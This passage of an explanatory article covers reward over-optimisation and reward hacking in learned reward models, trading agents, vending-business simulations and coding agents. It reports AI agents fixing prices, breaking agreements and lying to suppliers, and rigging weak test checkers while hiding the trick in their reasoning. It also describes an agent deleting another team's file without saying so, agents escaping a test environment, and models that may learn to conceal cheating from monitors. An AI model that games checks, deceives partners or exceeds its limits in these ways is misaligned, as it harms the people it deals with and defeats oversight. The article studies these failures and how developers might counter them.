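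They then examined two reward models, networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. The scores of 16,000 ordinary generated answers looked roughly normal, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found little to exploit. Using the best of these inputs 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by 0.026 at a divergence of about 13. So heavy tails probably don't explain the failures of those two models, but the models are small and old by current standards. The errors of real reward models are also unlikely to be independent of quality. A designer can rule out this particular failure by clipping the reward or otherwise capping it.

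### Learned rewards and the amount of data

Learned reward models show the same rise and fall as the simulators. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. Smaller models learned from its choices and served as proxies. The simplest way to optimise such a proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score follows

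true score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It would be back at zero when d = 5. The formula for reinforcement learning replaces βd with β log d. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but a KL penalty did no more than stop training early.

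Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and finds that the same formula fits them well. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data allows a designer to go. Their explanation treats optimisation as picking the best item from a normally distributed collection. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is therefore at most about

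√(2 × the smaller of K and ln 2M)

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. With 600 comparisons the data limit this to 3.8, and with 300,000 to 5.2. Five hundred times as much data thus raises the ceiling by little more than a third. The formula also gives a practical rule, which is to let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable true score closely followed the square root of ln M, even when random noise reversed a third of the judge's choices. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root. These tests only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they don't show what further training would do. The theory also assumes normally distributed quality, which excludes the heavy tails that worried Kwa and colleagues.

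### Do more capable agents exploit a wrong reward more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grow, and five of their nine cases fit that expectation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives evidence against it. The paper compares language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy. The larger model started out better and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same for both.

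The two results are compatible. The language models differed in size by a factor of five, while Pan and colleagues' networks differed by a factor of at least a hundred. Both language models could also write many kinds of fluent answers before the experiment began, so the larger one probably had few ways to exploit the proxy that the smaller one lacked. A very small traffic network, by contrast, may be unable to learn to block the ramp.

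Greater ability can also improve performance on the intended objective. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving without shooting and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running, so they earned a high survival reward without flying.

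## Language-model agents rewarded for profit or for passing a check

A reward model that imitates human judgement makes errors that an agent can exploit. Developers don't need one when a computer can check the result directly, for example by calculating a trading profit or running tests on a program.

Yang and colleagues describe this kind of training as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete, and the discount factor is commonly 1. A model that writes 2,000 tokens about a stock therefore gets a single reward for all of them, which is an extreme case of the credit-assignment problem.

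### A profit that may be luck

Anyone can calculate a stock's return exactly, but one return is weak evidence that buying the stock was a good decision. Suppose a careful analyst picks stocks that beat the market by 0.5 percent on average over ten days, while a guesser's picks only match it. If each pick's result has a standard deviation of 8 percent, the guesser's pick still earns more than the analyst's in 48 percent of comparisons. In those cases, training on the return reinforces the guess and whatever reasoning came with it.

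Noise like this would average out over enough independent trials, but there is only one market history. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on one year of Chinese stock prices, from July 2024 to June 2025. Each day the model was given a briefing of about 30,000 tokens on company news, prices and expert comments, along with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose a few stocks. Its reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies.

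A year contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods, so a model can earn a high reward by remembering which stocks rose. Sun and colleagues argue that their model did this when they trained it with market return as the only reward. The explanations it wrote became much less accurate, because the reward did not depend on them.

### How Trade-R1 checks the reasoning

To discourage lucky guesses, Sun and colleagues had a second language model judge the reasoning. A search program first finds the passages in the briefing that mention the chosen stocks and keeps those most similar to what the trading model wrote. The judge then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

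- how well the passages support the reasoning
- how well the decision follows from the reasoning
- how well the passages support the decision.

The average of the three is the reasoning score s. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining it with the market reward r. The first adds a fixed bonus, for a total of r + 2s. The second, which they prefer, multiplies the market reward by a factor that depends on s:

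reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

reward = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

The next table shows why the formula treats gains and losses differently. It compares this rule with simply multiplying r by s.

| Market reward | Rule | Reward with s = 0.2 | Reward with s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | r × s | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| −4% | r × s | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| +4% | Trade-R1 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| −4% | Trade-R1 | −7.2 | −4.4 |

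If the reward is the return multiplied by a reasoning score, bad reasoning reduces the penalty for a loss. Sun and colleagues trained a model this way, and its average reasoning score was 0.71 on profitable choices and 0.58 on losing ones. The model makes each choice before the outcome is known, so it presumably reasoned worse where losses were more likely. With the Trade-R1 rule, better reasoning always raises the reward, and the average score on losing choices was 0.97.

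The rule weakens the reward for luck but doesn't remove it. A guess with a reasoning score of 0 that gains 10 percent gets a reward of 5, while a perfectly reasoned choice that gains 3 percent gets 4.5. Sun and colleagues calculate that halving the reward for unsupported gains cuts the variance from market noise by three quarters. But they trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each briefing. This cancels the halving if all the answers to a briefing are profitable and equally badly reasoned.

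The rule also encourages risk when the reasoning is good. At s = 0.97, it multiplies gains by 1.47 and losses by 1.03, so a coin toss between gaining and losing 4 percent has an average reward of 0.88, even though its average market reward is zero.

### Better explanations, similar profits

Sun and colleagues tested the models from July to October 2025 on Chinese stocks and on American ones, which the models had not seen in training. They averaged the results for each trained version over five random seeds.

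| Version | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Market reward only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Fixed bonus for reasoning | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Trade-R1 rule | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |
| Stock index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |

The check clearly improved the explanations. In the Chinese test, the rate of invented claims was 23 percent with the market reward alone and 0.1 percent with the Trade-R1 rule, but the two versions earned almost the same return. On American stocks, the model earned more before training than any trained version, although its lead over the Trade-R1 version was smaller than the variation between seeds.

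The test lasted four months, during which both markets rose strongly. A Sharpe ratio estimated over that period has a standard error of about 1.7, far larger than most of the differences in the study. The Chinese index had a higher Sharpe ratio (3.3) than any of the models, including the Trade-R1 version (3.0).

The quality of the check mattered more than its presence. When the judge had to read the whole briefing instead of selected passages, the trained model's return in China fell to 26.5 percent, below the untrained model's, and its reasoning score fell to 0.81. Sun and colleagues attribute this to language models' difficulty finding the relevant facts in long documents.

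The reasoning score is also a proxy. It measures whether an argument fits the briefing, but an argument can fit perfectly and still be useless for predicting prices. In one published example, the model had to look for troubled companies with new managers. It wrote repeatedly that the briefing mentioned no new managers, yet it kept considering companies with good recent results as possible turnarounds. A judge has to notice that the good results are true but don't support that conclusion.

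The judge can also miss contrary evidence, because the search program selects passages that resemble the model's text. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset point and acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to fool the judge. The model's high reasoning scores can't rule out that it had already learned to do so, because the scores come from the same kind of check that it was trained to satisfy.

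An earlier system, Trading-R1 (2025), also used a curriculum to train a language model to reason about trades. Sun and colleagues think it is still driven largely by outcomes, which could lead it to exploit volatility instead of learning sound reasoning. They didn't test Trading-R1, so their criticism is based on its design. The closest thing to evidence is their own market-only version, whose profits held up in China while its reasoning deteriorated.

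### A vending business told to make money

A prompt can also give an agent the goal of making a profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Its score is averaged over five runs. The aim, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), is to "maximize money balance over time". In a version called the Arena, several agents run competing machines and can write to each other.

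In a round published in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

The agents treated their rivals badly. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its profit on each bottle by only 1.5 percent and could attract customers from both rivals.

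TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 but didn't tell it for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers elsewhere. It ignored complaints that deserved a refund, though it didn't promise customers refunds and then withhold them, as Andon Labs had once seen Claude Opus 4.6 do.

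Earlier models behaved similarly. Futurism describes a run in which Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with competitors more overall.

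### A goal in a prompt is not a reward

Vending-Bench instructs a model to make money and scores it on its final balance, but doesn't use that balance as a training reward. The model's parameters stay the same throughout the simulated year, so a lie that brings a discount doesn't make the model more likely to lie in its next run. The results therefore show how models already trained on other rewards carry out an instruction to make money, but they can't show that rewarding profit teaches agents to deceive.

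This also explains why models with the same instruction behave so differently. Andon Labs found fewer cartels with Opus 4.8 than with earlier models, and none of the kind of deception it had seen in them, but Opus 4.8 also earned less. Each model brings habits and limits from its training. If maximising the balance were all that determined an agent's conduct, better optimisers would converge on similar strategies. A user can change a prompt at once, for example by adding that the agent must honour refunds, but changing a trained habit usually requires more training.

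The test still gives reason for caution about using the balance as a training reward. The balance counts a dollar earned through good service the same as a dollar the agent owed a customer but kept. These models already make false claims and break agreements, and training on the balance could reinforce both if they raise it in the simulator. Andon Labs' results don't isolate whether they do.

According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs says nobody has established that AI models distinguish simulations from real business as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life. The agents' bluffing may therefore be a concern even if it harmed nobody in the game.

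### Programs that pass without working

Coding offers a cleaner test of training on a checkable result, because researchers can score the same program with a weak checker and a strict one. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), the weak checker was an ordinary testing tool that ran the agent's files, and an agent could make it report a pass without solving the problem. The strict checker called the program directly and compared its answers with the correct ones, which blocked the three known tricks.

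Hu and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 difficult programming problems and kept 163 others for testing. They rewarded the models for passing the weak checker and for laying out their reasoning in the required format, and used the strict checker only to audit the results.

In the first experiment, the prompt described the tricks. Over 500 training steps, the share of programs that passed the weak checker rose for all four models, while the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero. Hu and colleagues tested five wordings of the prompt, ranging from requesting the tricks to forbidding them. Forbidding them delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

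In the second experiment, the models were trained on documents describing the testing tools before reinforcement learning, and the prompt didn't mention cheating. A gap between the two pass rates again opened in all four models, mostly because of the known tricks. The reasoning hid the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30 percent of confirmed cheats by the two Qwen models and nearly 100 percent of those by Llama and Gemma.

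The problems were hard for such small models, so honest work seldom earned a reward. The study shows how readily models learn a trick when training has little else to reinforce, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that a model can usually solve. Hu and colleagues also supplied the documents from which the models learned about the tricks, though they chose a kind that coding models could plausibly encounter.

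Some programs written by the Qwen models passed even the strict checker, mostly because they contained the expected answers to its tests. Such a program can pass any checker that uses the same tests and still fail on a new input.

Cheating also spread to models that Hu and colleagues had not trained. They showed each model ten programs that a cheating agent had written for other problems, then asked it to write its own. They counted a program as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak checker and failed the strict one.

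| Model shown the ten programs | Share of its programs that cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

These programs came from the agent whose tricks spread most easily. With another agent's programs, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 18.6 percent.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that agents can start cheating without seeing an example. In experiments with six frontier models, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would count. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Like Vending-Bench, these experiments changed what the agents read, not how they were trained.

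### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker defines a model's cheating rate as the share of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

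The definition covers more than fooling a test. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table's figures come from the tracker and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

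| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates describe finished models in chosen scenarios, so they don't measure how often the models cheat in everyday use or show which training rewards produced the differences. The rates for Google's models vary nearly as much as those in the whole table, so the developer alone is a poor predictor of a model's rate.

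Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a second measure. It looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any run in which a model left the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. It had not prompted any model to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates for five models, from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that labelled the runs may miss some cases. The models didn't always admit cheating when asked.

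The AISI and Gray Swan cheating rates aren't comparable because the two evaluations used different tasks and defined cheating differently. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of AISI's runs, and the newer GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 percent of Gray Swan's.

Agents that cheat on tests can also cause problems outside them. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also cites an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

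### Stricter checks, process rewards and penalties

The most direct fix is a better check. The developer of a coding agent could reward only programs that pass the strict checker, and change the test inputs so that memorised answers don't help. But a strict checker may also reject correct programs, for example over how they format an answer. Hu and colleagues found that fewer cheats got through when a second agent reviewed the code, but the reviewer sometimes rejected genuine solutions. Rejecting a cheat may not be enough if other agents can see it. In Vaid's experiments, 34 percent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

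Yang and colleagues describe process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of only the whole, giving the model feedback on how it reached a result. People can label the steps, but this is expensive. A cheaper method estimates a step's value from how often the model reaches a correct answer after it, but one study found that this often produces worse labels. In trading, even perfect labels for each step would not show whether sound reasoning earns a profit.

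The effect of a penalty depends heavily on how well the developer can detect cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem passes 5 percent of the time, while a cheat always passes unless a detector flags it. A pass earns a reward of 1, and a flagged program receives a penalty. The detector wrongly flags 2 percent of honest attempts.

| Cheats detected | Penalty | Average reward for honest work | Average reward for cheating |
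|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 11 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With the weak detector, a penalty large enough to make cheating worse than honest work also makes honest work worse than submitting nothing, which earns 0. With the better detector, a small penalty is enough. If the problems were easy enough that honest attempts passed 90 percent of the time, honest work would earn an average of 0.86, and a penalty of 1 would make cheating the worse choice even with the weak detector.

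Penalising a model when its reasoning reveals cheating is riskier. Hu and colleagues cite two studies, by Baker and colleagues and by Hadida and colleagues, in which such penalties could lead models to conceal what they were doing. The cheating might then continue, and developers would have lost one way of detecting it.

The objection to all these repairs is that an agent can exploit each added term too, and the evidence supports this. A model trained on r × s reasoned worse when it lost money, and some programs passed the strict checker with memorised answers. The theorem on hackable proxies gives reason to expect more such cases, since almost any useful proxy diverges from the goal in some cases.

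An imperfect repair can still help. Forbidding the tricks reduced cheating in Hu and colleagues' training runs, and the Trade-R1 rule nearly eliminated invented claims in its Chinese test. An added check is useful if the remaining tricks are harder to find than honest solutions, or do less damage than the ones it blocks.

Developers also need at least one check that they don't use as a reward. Hu and colleagues kept the strict checker out of training, so its pass rate revealed the cheating that the weak checker missed. If they had rewarded the models for passing the strict checker, they would have needed new test inputs or human reviewers to find the programs with memorised answers.
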